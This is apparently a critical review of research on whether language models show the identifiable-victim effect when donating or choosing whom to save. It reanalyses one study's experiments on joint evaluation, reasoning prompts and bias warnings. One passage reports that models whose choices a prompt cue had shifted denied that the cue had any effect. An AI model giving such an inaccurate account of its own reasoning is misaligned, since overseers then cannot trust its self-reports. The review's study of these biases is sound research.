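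| Belief in impact | Stating the impact raises gifts and removes any effect of names and stories |
| Length | Irrelevant sentences raise gifts as much as a story does, compared with the short version |
| Associations of particular names | Gifts differ from name to name, with little or no average gain over an unnamed child |
| Number of victims | Eight children receive less than one, whether or not they have names |

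More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model. A story might raise gifts partly by making the donation seem more useful. Stating the donation's impact would then shrink the story's effect without removing it. So far, the results of Experiments 8 and 9 best fit a response to the story itself, but neither experiment included irrelevant text of equal length or stated what a dollar would buy. With four runs of each prompt on 16 models, the full design would need 48,640 answers, slightly fewer than the 51,955 that Raiyan collected.

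## Choosing between a named person and others side by side

In separate evaluation, a model reads one appeal at a time and doesn't have to choose between recipients. It can give $3 after Rokia's letter and another $3 after the famine letter, because each prompt comes with its own five dollars. In joint evaluation, the model sees the cases together, and giving more to one person leaves less for another. Hospitals and charities more often face this kind of choice. The same model can favour different people in separate and joint evaluation.

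### Why a comparison can change the answer

The psychologist Christopher Hsee's evaluability hypothesis holds that some facts mean little until there is something to compare them with. Someone who reads only the famine letter can't easily tell whether three million hungry children call for a larger gift than 300,000 would, whereas a life story can affect a reader without a comparison. Next to a letter about one girl, the number becomes the most obvious thing about the famine, so the hypothesis predicts that the larger group will do better in joint evaluation.

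Models have reversed their preferences when the format changed. When the 14 models in *FairFund-Bench* rated requests for aid one at a time, they gave Asian applicants a priority 0.05 points higher than white applicants on a five-point scale. When the same models ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian applicants 0.067 positions lower than white applicants. Both differences are tiny, but a study that used only one format would have missed the reversal.

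The question can also change what a model takes into account. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told models that they were one of four pirates dividing a treasure. Some prompts asked whether the model found its share acceptable, and others asked whether it wanted to keep its share or swap it for another pirate's. Three of the models wrote out their reasoning. When these three could see every share, asking whether their own was acceptable mostly led them to reason about fair division, while offering a swap led them to work out which share was worth most to themselves.

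### Rokia and the general fund

Experiment 4 in Raiyan's study used 3,903 answers to compare separate appeals with a joint one. Some prompts contained only Rokia's letter and some only the famine statistics. In the joint condition, the model could give any part of its $5 to Rokia, any part to a general fund for the millions affected by the food crisis, and keep the rest.

| | Seen alone | Side by side |
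|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.94 | $2.47 |
| Statistical victims | $2.78 | $1.28 |
| Gap | $0.16 | $1.19 |

When the models saw only one cause, they gave slightly more to Rokia than to the statistical victims (d = 0.14). When they saw both, they gave Rokia nearly twice as much as the statistical victims. They also gave more in total, keeping $1.31 on average instead of about $2. Compared with when each cause was shown alone, Rokia received 47 cents less and the statistical victims received $1.50 less.

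Raiyan nevertheless concludes that joint evaluation weakens the effect, and recommends it to reduce bias in systems that allocate aid. This conclusion relies on another figure, the joint condition's average of $2.85, which is about halfway between the two separate averages. The difference between Rokia alone and this joint average has a d of 0.07, half the original 0.14, and Raiyan's summary of remedies lists joint evaluation as halving the effect.

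That calculation compares Rokia alone with Rokia and the famine together, so it doesn't measure a preference between the two causes. Any model whose joint average fell between its two separate averages would appear less biased, even if it then gave all the money to Rokia.

It is also unclear what the $2.85 refers to. The methods section describes the main outcome in the joint condition as the amount given to Rokia, but she received $2.47, and the two causes together received about $3.75. The figure may come from an ordinary donation question that the models answered after reading both texts. The published p-values suggest that about half of all answers came from the joint condition, which would make sense if the models did two tasks there.

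The halfway position also depends on combining the two temperatures. With half of the answers in the joint condition, its average works out at about $2.80 at temperature 0, slightly below the average for statistical victims at that temperature ($2.82). At temperature 0.7 it is about $2.87, almost the same as the average for Rokia ($2.88).

If adding statistics to Rokia's story did lower gifts a little, the reason could be that a story full of numbers is less moving, not that readers weighed one cause against another. People gave much less when Small and colleagues added famine figures to Rokia's letter, and *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a paper on data visualization, treats such results as evidence that statistics numb empathy.

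The division of the money is therefore the best evidence in Experiment 4, and it points to a stronger preference for Rokia in joint evaluation. It is weaker evidence of how strong that preference is. A donor who believes that a dollar does 5% more good with Rokia has a reason to give her all the money, because $5 is too little to change either cause's need for more. Someone with a strong preference might still split the money evenly because they like to support everything. A two-to-one ratio could come from either kind of donor or from a mixture of models that behave differently, although Raiyan reports that most of the models favoured Rokia.

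The prompt may also have helped her. It always mentions Rokia before the fund, and the reply has to state her amount first, so the fund gets its share only after the model has already committed money to her. Reversing the order in half of the prompts would show how much this matters. The alternative to Rokia is also a "general fund", which may sound like a less direct way of helping than a gift to a child. (The three published averages add up to $5.06. Rounding to the nearest cent can explain at most two cents of the excess, so some replies probably broke the rule that the amounts must total $5.)

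In the human study that inspired the experiment, by Kogut and Ritov, joint evaluation removed the single child's advantage over the group (Raiyan describes the finding more strongly, as a reversal). In the models, it increased Rokia's lead. But Kogut and Ritov identified the children in both cases and varied their number, whereas the models in Raiyan's experiment compared an identified girl with unidentified millions. Identification could have preserved Rokia's lead, and Kogut and Ritov's design would not show such an effect.

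### The price of identification in lives

A choice between lives can measure the strength of a preference better than a division of money. The experimenter asks a model whether to save one identified person or a group of unidentified people, and varies the group's size. The size at which the model is equally likely to choose either side is the number of unidentified people it values as much as one identified person.

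A simple formula turns the choices into this price. Each option has a utility, a number that represents how much the model favours it. If U_A and U_B are the utilities of options A and B, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)))

where exp(x) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When the utilities are equal, the probability is 50%. It approaches 100% as A's advantage grows.

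The utility of saving *n* unidentified people is *a* ln(*n*), where ln is the natural logarithm and *a* is how strongly the model responds to the number of people saved. Saving *n* identified people has a utility of *a* ln(*n*) + *b*, so *b* is the bonus for identification. Because ln(1) is zero, saving one identified person has a utility of *b*. A group of unidentified people is worth the same as one identified person when *a* ln(*n*) = *b*, which gives *n* = exp(*b*/*a*).

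Suppose that a is 1.5 and b is 0.6. These values are invented. One identified person is then worth exp(0.4), or about 1.5 unidentified people, and the model's choices would look like this:

| Unidentified people on the other side | Probability of saving the identified person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 5% |

Many models also favour whichever option comes first, which can distort estimates of how much they value an identified person. Suppose being identified adds 0.6 to an option's utility and coming first adds 0.5. In a choice between one identified and one unidentified person, the model would save the identified person 75% of the time when that option came first and 52.5% of the time when it came second. An experimenter who always put the identified person first would estimate the bonus for being identified at 1.1 and conclude that the model values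 one identified person as much as 2.1 unidentified people. If the identified person always came second, the estimates would be 0.1 and 1.07 people. Asking every question in both orders and averaging the two estimates of the bonus gives the correct 0.6.

The number of unidentified people a model values as much as one identified person also depends on a, so a high number is not always a sign of a strong preference for identified people. If the bonus stays at 0.6 but a falls to 0.1, the model still saves the identified person in 65% of one-to-one choices, but the number rises to exp(6), or about 400. This happens because the model barely responds to how many people are at stake. Two of the models in Raiyan's Experiment 7 ignored the number of victims when deciding how much to give, so this is a realistic possibility. A study of identification should therefore publish a and b separately.

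The same formula can test for a singularity effect. If identification adds the same bonus to a group as to an individual, eight identified people are worth about 12 unidentified ones, but only eight if the bonus applies just to individuals.

Experiment 4 can't show how many lives a model would give up to save one identified person because, unlike a choice between lives, it doesn't specify what each option achieves. A model with the invented values would save one identified girl instead of three million people less than one time in a billion. The same model could still give Rokia twice as much as it gives the famine fund, because its five dollars wouldn't save three million people.

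### Exchange rates in existing studies

*Utility Engineering* introduced this way of measuring how much language models value different lives. It shows a model two possible states of the world, asks which the model prefers, and accepts only "A" or "B" as an answer. Each pair appears in both orders. It estimates the utility of each outcome from thousands of these choices, then calculates exchange rates, the amounts of two goods that a model values equally.

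*Utility Engineering* uses a formula similar to the one above. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying from one choice to the next along a bell curve, with its own average and spread. The probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference between their averages divided by their combined spread. Because each outcome has its own spread, the formula can represent a model's preferences as firm for some outcomes and uncertain for others.

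An exchange rate makes sense only if the model's choices are consistent. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of utilities can explain its choices. *Utility Engineering* looked for such cycles among 500 outcomes in 23 models and found that they were rarer in larger models, making up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest. This is good evidence that large models' choices are consistent enough to yield an exchange rate.

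Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models. The options were political policies and numbers of lives saved among people of different nationalities and religions and among different animal species. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit.

The researchers then tested whether these preferences affected how well the models wrote. They asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition, and told them a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Texts written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat texts written for one it ranked low in 51.2% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with chance. The models were able to write better texts, because those written after a plea to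 try hard won 76.8% of the time.

A measured trade-off of 1.5 lives would therefore describe how a model chooses, but might not show what outcomes it would work toward. This limits what we can conclude about a model's goals more than about its advice. A model advising on aid makes recommendations much like the choices in the test, and Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which models' donation advice did follow their measured preferences.

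Neither study shows how much more a model values a person for being identified. Zhou and Ackerman compared groups that differed in nationality, religion or species, and never identified anyone in them. *Utility Engineering* reports preferences about specific individuals, but those preferences depend on who the individuals are. Measuring the effect of identification requires comparing a named stranger with unnamed people who are otherwise the same, in matched prompts. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have done this.

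### How easily such choices shift

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest in form. It asked models from five families which of two groups to save from death, with one to ten people in each group. The groups differed in gender, age, wealth, nationality or handedness. Each comparison appeared eight times in total, including both orders.

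Blandfort and colleagues then added a short cue that favoured one group, such as a statement that the user would be happy if the model chose it. In a separate set of prompts, the same cue favoured the other group. The cues changed the choice rates by 15.0 percentage points on average. Rerunning the original prompts changed the rates by only 1.1 points, so random variation explains very little of the shift.

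In the invented example, identification also had a 15-point effect, raising the chance of being saved in a one-to-one choice from 50% to 65%. A cue of average size would therefore look like a preference worth about half a life, even in a model that didn't care about identification. Rokia's description could produce that result by itself if it contained anything like an appeal to the reader. Variation between reruns would change the exchange rate between named and unnamed lives by only about 3%.

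In the choices between groups, 17.7% of the statistically significant shifts went against the cue. For example, DeepSeek saved six old people over five young ones when it had no cue, but after a sentence in favour of the old people, it saved the young ones in six of eight runs. If models treat an emotional description as an attempt at manipulation, identifying a victim could lower that person's chances of being saved.

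Asking the models would not settle this. After some of the choices, Blandfort and colleagues asked the model whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence it and whether that had worked. When choices had shifted significantly against the cue, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had any effect in 78% of cases.

Their design would work well for testing identification. One prompt would name nobody, a second would name someone in the first group, and a third would name someone in the second group. Comparing the answers would show whether a name helps both groups equally or, for example, helps a child but not a rich man. This matters because a model that appears neutral may be easier to push in one direction than the other. In 44% of the conditions where models had no detectable preference between the groups, cues for one group had a significantly different effect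 from cues for the other.

### Equal shares and lotteries

A forced choice between A and B also prevents a model from answering that neither person should have priority. When *FairFund-Bench* asked models to divide $10,000 between requests that differed only in names suggesting race or gender, the median model divided the money equally every time. When the applicants' circumstances also differed, making the comparison less obvious, the median model divided it equally for only 2% of the sets that varied race, and the average gap between white and other applicants rose from $36 to $121.

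A test that sets "Rokia, a seven-year-old girl" against "a seven-year-old girl" would be just as obvious, but models might not treat it the same way. In *FairFund-Bench*, models rarely split the money equally when otherwise identical requests gave different causes for the hardship. They may treat a bare name as a difference they should ignore and a life story as a relevant circumstance. If so, side-by-side tests would find no effect for names and a large one for stories. That would fit the results of Raiyan's Experiment 9, but it would partly reflect how visible the comparison was. The question would also have to avoid naming a criterion such as need or merit, because naming one enlarged the dollar gaps.

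A kidney can't be divided, so the equivalent of an equal share is a lottery. Two studies of kidney allocation reached opposite conclusions about whether models use one. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) described two patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependents and asked models who should get a kidney. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when they had that option, and changing the option to "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference for most of them. People chose the coin considerably more often.

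*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found the reverse when people and models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. One patient had no history of harmful behaviour, and the other had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs but had since stopped. Among people, 67.6% chose the first patient. Models that reasoned before answering chose that patient in only 9.4% of cases, and other models did so in 24.7%. Most models left the choice to chance almost every time. The models agreed with people that the second patient was responsible for the behaviour, but they rated a decision based on it as more unfair than people did (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9).

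Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast to the scenarios. In their version, the patients differed only in the harmful behaviour, which had no effect on the medical outcome and which the models did not use to choose between them. Renaming the random option "flip a coin" did not change the result, which rules out its wording as the cause. The later study also used newer models, which may explain part of the difference.

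A named and an unnamed patient in equal need would resemble the later scenario more closely, so many models might well choose a lottery, which would change what a forced-choice result means. Suppose a model picks the lottery in 90% of one-to-one choices and favours the identified person by 65 to 35 in the rest. The identified person is saved 51.5% of the time, because the lottery gives each person half of the 90% and the remaining 10% adds 6.5 points. If the same model were forced to choose, it might save the identified person 65% of the time. The resulting estimate that it values that person at 1.5 lives would greatly exaggerate how much identification matters when the model is free to treat people equally. A good test would offer the lottery in half of the prompts.

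Even in the later study, not every model used lotteries. Llama 4 Scout never randomized and almost always gave the kidney to the patient without harmful behaviour, so researchers would have to measure how often each model chooses a lottery.

### Choosing whom to harm

All of these choices are about whom to help. No published test appears to make a model choose between harming an identified person and harming an unidentified one. Identification might matter more in that choice, because harm to a specific person is harder to treat as abstract. It might also matter less, if the model resists harming anyone, largely regardless of who it is.

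Existing studies use similar dilemmas but do not isolate the effect of identifying a victim. Moral Machine dilemmas involve choosing who lives and who dies, but the choice is between types of people, such as children or pedestrians. Sauter and Schirmer included dilemmas about killing one person to save others, but did not compare a named victim with an unnamed one.

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, studied how models judge people who have already suffered harm. In one story, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, and in a second version the classmate breaks it. Five models rated Lucia's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the iPad was broken, although she had done nothing different. People rated it 0.5 points higher. Lucia is named in both versions, so the result concerns victimhood, not identification,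 and the models could not harm or spare her.

In Liu's study, three of the five models gave no usable rating of the victim in a story about a sexual assault, in up to 30 attempts. A test that asks a model to choose a victim would probably produce more refusals, which could distort the result. If a model refused only when the potential victim had a name, leaving out its refusals would remove the cases in which identification had the strongest effect.

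A harm test could reuse the pairs from the rescue test and change only the question, from which person will be saved to which person will be killed. If the same utilities govern both decisions, a model that saves the identified person in 65% of one-to-one choices should choose that person to be killed in 35% of them. A figure well below 35% would mean that identification protects people from harm more than it helps them to be rescued.

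## What reasoning instructions and warnings do

An organisation that uses a model to allocate aid can't easily change how the developer trained it, but it can change the prompt. It could try to reduce the identifiable-victim effect by asking the model to think before it answers, or by warning it about the effect. Raiyan tested both, with the same hunger letters, $5.00 and participant persona as before.

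### Four versions of one prompt

In Experiment 6, the model read an appeal and the donation question, followed by one of three reasoning instructions or none. The first was general and asked the model to think step by step about the situation, the impact of its donation, how many people it could help and the most effective use of charitable dollars. The second asked it to think about how the victims feel, what they suffer and how the gift would change their lives. The third asked it to consider lives saved per dollar, the extra good the donation would do and how to maximise total welfare.

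| Instruction | Identified victim | Statistical victims | Gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | +$0.17 | 0.15 |
| General | $3.26 | $2.84 | +$0.42 | 0.41 |
| Feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | +$0.29 | 0.28 |
| Lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

No instruction lowered the average gift to either kind of victim, although Raiyan had expected the general and lives-saved instructions to lower gifts to the identified victim, as deliberation had seemed to do in people. The general instruction raised the average gift by 26 cents for the identified victim and by one cent for the statistical victims, which widened the gap. The lives-saved instruction closed the gap, mainly by raising the average gift to the statistical victims by 40 cents.

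Raiyan concludes that step-by-step reasoning nearly triples the effect. The spread of the answers hardly changed, so this is a real increase in the gap, but it may be partly chance. If repeated runs of one text at one temperature add no information, as the averages in Experiment 1 suggest, the difference between two of these gaps has a standard error of about 17 cents. The increase of 25 cents is then 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a change that large about 15% of the time. The 50-cent difference between the general and lives-saved instructions is 2.9 standard errors. It is therefore fairly clear that the content of the instruction matters, and less clear that general reasoning makes the effect larger. (Raiyan's own test of the differences seems to cover only about 7,200 of the 8,238 trials.)

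The models also disagreed. With the general instruction, GPT-OSS-20B strongly favoured the statistical victims (d = −1.10), and Granite 3.3 8B showed no preference.

### Whether the models reasoned first

Raiyan says the gap is larger because a model told to think step by step writes a series of emotional justifications, each reinforcing the last. But the general instruction also directs the model to consider the impact of its donation. Only Rokia's letter describes that impact, so a model that followed the instruction closely would find more reasons to give to Rokia, with or without emotional language.

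It is also unclear how many models reasoned before choosing an amount. The instruction tells them to think before answering, but the required format puts the donation first and the explanation last. If a model follows this format and does not reason beforehand, the instruction can affect the donation only through its wording. Other models may break the format and reason first, or reason in a separate passage before the reply, which some do without being told to.

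Analysing the reasoning in the models' replies would settle much of this, but Raiyan leaves that to future work. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) offers a method. It uses a list of 16 moral rationales to classify what models write before they choose in trolley dilemmas. If Raiyan is right, emotional rationales should build up before the donation appears, and replies with more of them should give more to Rokia.

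Two other studies suggest why the order and format matter. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) tested whether loaded wording pushes models towards wrong answers when they compare quantities. Free-form reasoning greatly reduced these errors, but reasoning in a fixed format with separate fields helped less. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that the answer a model favours without reasoning skews both its written reasoning and how it uses that reasoning. A model that already leaned towards Rokia could therefore favour her more after reasoning, even if its reasoning was not emotional.

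### Reasoning about moral dilemmas

Research on moral dilemmas tests reasoning instructions more cleanly, though for different biases. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, than people did. They were also more altruistic than people in problems that set self-interest against the common good, which is consistent with the large gifts in Raiyan's experiments.

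A second study by Cheung and colleagues, with 474 people, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, while people did not. In an example from 404 Media, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model with this bias says "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it. Both biases reappeared in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The last study compared versions of Llama 3.1. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the chatbot version had both biases, while the base model and a version trained on data from psychology experiments had neither.

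Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, disputes that the "no" answers reveal a change in moral judgment. Huang's formula for the probability of an answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ can be read as the model's preference in the dilemma and m as the effect of the wording, which is added in one version of the question and subtracted in the other. A smaller s means a more decisive model. With invented values of 0.5 for θ and 1 for both m and s, the model favours the same option 82% of the time with one wording and 38% with the other. θ is the same in both cases, and a researcher can recover it only by asking both versions.

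These biases can't explain the gap in Raiyan's experiments, because models get the same question after both letters and answer with an amount. But if a researcher asked whether the money should go to Rokia instead of the famine fund, a model that tends to say "no" would seem to prefer the fund.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning reduces omission bias. Each of their 218 dilemmas has two versions. In one version of a dilemma about an injured deer, a friend is waiting for your permission to kill it and end its suffering. In the other, the friend will kill it unless you intervene. A model that chooses inaction in both versions lets the deer suffer in the first and die in the second. The table gives averages for eight models.

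| Instruction | Inaction in both | Action in both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the reverse case, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

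Omission bias fell when the models reasoned before committing to an answer and rose when they gave a tentative answer first. Lee and colleagues suggest that later reasoning may rationalise the first answer. The instructions also differed in other ways, so the order may not fully explain the result, but answering first could also affect the results of experiments like Raiyan's, where the required format puts the answer before the reasoning.

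Step-by-step reasoning also helped less than the fall in omission bias suggests. Inaction in both versions fell by 16 percentage points, but only about half of that shift was to consistent answers. The other half was to action in both versions, the opposite bias. An instruction could likewise close the average gap between Rokia and the famine victims while some models still favour Rokia and others favour the famine victims.

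### Models trained to reason

Developers can also train a model to reason before it answers, rather than instruct it to in the prompt. Raiyan writes that models trained this way invert the effect. The closest comparison in Experiment 1 is between DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. Only R1 was built to reason first. V3 gave identified victims 71 cents more than statistical ones, while R1 gave them 30 cents less. R1 gave less than V3 to both groups, by $1.52 for identified victims and 51 cents for statistical ones. But the two models also differ in other ways, and R1 showed no gap at temperature 0.

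The claim fits the other models poorly. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) classes GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 as reasoning models. Raiyan places the first two in the inverted group, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave identified victims 87 cents more. GPT-5.2 may not have reasoned at all, because its reasoning setting is off by default.

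De Melo and colleagues found a hint that newer models rely less on emotional cues. Models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. After each round, they saw the other player's facial expression. Older models and people from an earlier study, taken together, cooperated in 54.6% of rounds when the expressions signalled cooperation and 43.6% when they signalled competition. In the newer reasoning models, the effect of expressions depended more on other conditions, and the other player's strategy and reputation mattered most. These models also differ from the older ones in size and training data, so reasoning may not be the cause.

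There is better evidence that reasoning makes models less generous. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had each model divide money in the dictator game 100 times.

| Developer | Share given without trained reasoning | Share given with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 49.6% | 42.0% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 47.3% | 29.7% |
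| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 48.8% | 27.6% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 41.0% | 32.1% |

The Anthropic comparison is the cleanest because it tests the same model with extended thinking off and on. Instructions to reason had a similar effect in a public goods game, where players choose whether to pay into a shared fund. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it reasoned through 15 steps first. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models contributed less in these games.

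In Experiment 6, by contrast, reasoning instructions raised gifts, probably partly because they told the models to think about victims and the good a donation could do. GPT-4o's reasoning in one of Li and Shirado's trials instead ended with protecting its own interests. None of these games tests the effect of identifying a victim, so a less generous model could still show a gap of any size between its gifts to Rokia and to the famine victims.

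*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether more reasoning reduces bias. Seven models from four developers read 30 management scenarios covering six biases, including framing and anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate). Each scenario came with and without the biasing detail. On a scale where 0 means the detail had no effect and 1 is the maximum, reasoning models were 0.031 more biased than their counterparts, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .157). No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned longer. Framing still affected the models, but it shifted their answers in the opposite direction to the usual one in people. According to Kraishan's summary, *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), a study of 45 models, found that two reasoning models resisted framing better but showed no comparable gain on other biases.

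Kraishan also counted the tokens each model spent on reasoning. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether the maximum was 1,024 or 8,192, and DeepSeek R1 used more than 1,000 even when asked to use none. So a study that only asks for more reasoning may not get it, and a repeat of Experiment 6 should record how much each model reasoned and whether it did so before giving the amount.

Reasoning can strengthen a bias. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), asking four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing greatly increased the effect of an option's position on the choice in three models and reversed the direction of that effect in the fourth. Experiments that ask a model to reason before choosing between two victims would still have to present each pair in both orders.

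### Telling models about the effect

In Experiment 2, half the prompts included the first Rokia experiment's lesson about the effect. The average gift to identified victims stayed at about $2.98, while the average gift to statistical victims fell from about $2.63 to about $2.45, so the gap grew from 36 to 54 cents.

This is nearly the reverse of the human result, which Raiyan says it closely replicates. In people, the lesson lowered gifts to Rokia but not to the statistical victims, which removed the gap instead of widening it. The only exception Raiyan reports is GPT-OSS-20B, which gave less to identified victims after the lesson (d = −0.59) but no less to statistical victims.

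The widening is uncertain. If repeated runs add no information, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the gap runs from a fall of 12 cents to a rise of 48 cents. That excludes a fall close to the one of about $1.56 in people, though the models' gap was much smaller to begin with.

Raiyan reports that 94.5% of models could correctly define the effect, but this must be a share of responses, because 15 of 16 models would be 93.8%. Raiyan calls the contrast between this knowledge and the models' gifts a "bias blind spot". But the printed question names the effect and covers only whether the model knows of it and whether it influenced the answer, so a "yes" is weak evidence of understanding. The lesson also contains no instruction to change behaviour. Under the persona, the model is supposed to answer as a person would, and the lesson describes people as reacting weakly to statistics.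 A model could follow both by giving the statistical victims less. Repeating the experiment without the persona would test this.

Experiment 3 used three statements about the effect. The first said that people react more strongly to specific people, and the second made the same point in reverse, saying that people react less strongly to statistics. The third called the preference irrational and told the model to be consistent and give where its money could do the most good. The effect sizes were 0.35, 0.30 and 0.27, and the differences between them could easily be chance (p = .66).

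Every prompt in Experiment 3 contained one of the statements, so the experiment can't show whether any of them helped. Other experiments don't provide a clear baseline either, because the gaps found without any statement ranged from 16 to 36 cents, and the average gap across the three statements was 33 cents. The request for consistency was also hard to follow, because each model received only one appeal and had no information about what it would have given after the other.

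Warnings have had mixed results for other biases. In *CogBias* (2026), instructions meant to counter bias raised the average accuracy of three models by 6.6 percentage points on questions about framing. They lowered it by 21.0 points on questions about hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards.

### Arithmetic and feelings

In Experiment 5, one of the two tasks from the Rokia experiments came before the appeal. The task was either arithmetic or giving one-word feelings about things such as a baby, a newborn kitten and a reunion with a loved one. The identified victim received $3.35 after the feelings task and $2.84 after the arithmetic. The published figures imply that the statistical victims received about $2.86 and $2.76, respectively. The gap was therefore about 49 cents after the feelings task and 8 cents after the arithmetic.

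Of the results in the four experiments, this one is closest to how people behave, since the same tasks mainly changed how much Small and colleagues' participants gave to Rokia. The difference between the gaps is also about 2.5 times its standard error when repeated runs count only once. But the reply format has no space for answers to the tasks, and Raiyan does not report whether the models completed them. Reading about babies and kittens just before a letter about a child may have been enough to produce the difference. Every group was also given a task, so it is unclear whether arithmetic reduced the gap or the feelings task increased it.

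### Which remedies reduce the gap

Raiyan's summary lists a change in d for each remedy, but some rows do not compare the same gap before and after. The last column below makes that comparison as far as the published figures allow.

| Remedy | Change in d listed by Raiyan | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Think about lives saved per dollar | 0.15 to −0.05 | 17 cents to −8 cents |
| Think about feelings | 0.15 to 0.28 | 17 to 29 cents |
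| Learn about the effect | 0.35 to 0.19 | 36 to 54 cents |
| Do arithmetic first | 0.51 to 0.08 | About 49 cents (after the feelings task) to 8 cents |
| See both causes together | 0.14 to 0.07 | 16 cents to $1.19 |

In the row on learning about the effect, 0.19 is how much gifts to statistical victims fell. The effect itself grew, from a d of about 0.37 to 0.56. In the arithmetic row, 0.51 matches the difference in gifts to the identified victim between the arithmetic and feelings tasks. Even if 0.51 is also the gap between identified and statistical victims after the feelings task, Raiyan's 84% reduction is calculated from a gap that the task may have inflated. The joint-evaluation row has the similar problem described earlier.

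Only the lives-saved instruction reduced the gap compared with an otherwise identical prompt. An arithmetic task may also reduce it, but this needs to be tested against a prompt with no task. Raiyan recommends that organisations tell models to reason about "expected impact per dollar, number of beneficiaries, and cost-effectiveness", and treats this as equivalent to the lives-saved instruction. Experiment 6 did not test that wording. The three recommended topics are also very close to those in the general instruction, which produced the widest gap.

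The lives-saved instruction tells the model what to maximise, so a model can close the gap by following it without becoming any more impartial. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more generally that correcting cognitive biases requires someone to choose which ones a model should keep. The models could not have calculated lives saved per dollar, because neither letter gives a cost. They may have given more to the famine victims simply because the instruction mentioned lives and the letter mentioned millions of people.

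Stating costs in the experiment could distinguish these possibilities. If a dollar feeds one child for two days through Rokia's programme and for one day through the famine fund, a model that maximises welfare should give more to Rokia, and it should give more to the fund if the costs are reversed. A model that the instruction has only pushed towards large numbers would give more to the fund in both cases.

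## Where the effect could come from

Raiyan's explanation is that training on human approval strengthened the effect, but at least three others fit the data about as well. The models may imitate participants in famous experiments, Rokia's letter may trigger something that works like emotion, or the models may infer that a gift to her will do more good. These explanations can overlap, because approval training and imitation concern how a model acquired the tendency, while emotion and inference concern what happens when it reads the letter. For example, a model could have learned from human raters to respond strongly to sad stories.

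### Training on human approval

Instruction tuning usually includes training on people's judgments of a model's answers. If raters prefer warm, sympathetic replies, this could teach the model to give more to a suffering child. Raiyan's best evidence is the pair of LLaMA 3 70B models, where d is 0.47 for the base model and 1.38 for the instruction-tuned one. Most of that difference comes from the spread of the answers, which the published averages and d values imply:

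| LLaMA 3 70B | Identified | Statistical | Gap | Pooled standard deviation | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | $1.83 | 0.47 |
| Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | $0.72 | 1.38 |

The instruction-tuned model gave both kinds of victim about $1.80 more than the base model did, but its gap between the two was only 13 cents wider. If its answers had varied as much as the base model's, its effect size (d) would have been 0.54. At temperature 0.7, the only setting at which the appendix lists both models, the gaps were 75 and 80 cents. The $5 limit may hide a larger difference, because the instruction-tuned model could not give Rokia more.

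The base model's gap is also very uncertain. Its averages at temperature 0.7 are consistent with eight texts, four of each type, each getting the same answer on every run. If so, the standard error of the 75-cent gap is about $1.50, and the comparison can't show whether further training widened, narrowed or didn't change the gap.

The 8B pair doesn't show whether instruction tuning increased the effect, because the instruction-tuned model always gave $5 and most of the base model's answers were unreadable. Raiyan writes that instruction tuning increased the effect more than tenfold in some cases, but the study has only two pairs, and in the usable one d tripled. Raiyan also points to GPT-OSS-120B, which showed a much larger effect than GPT-OSS-20B. Those two models differ in size, and nothing indicates that the larger one had more approval training.

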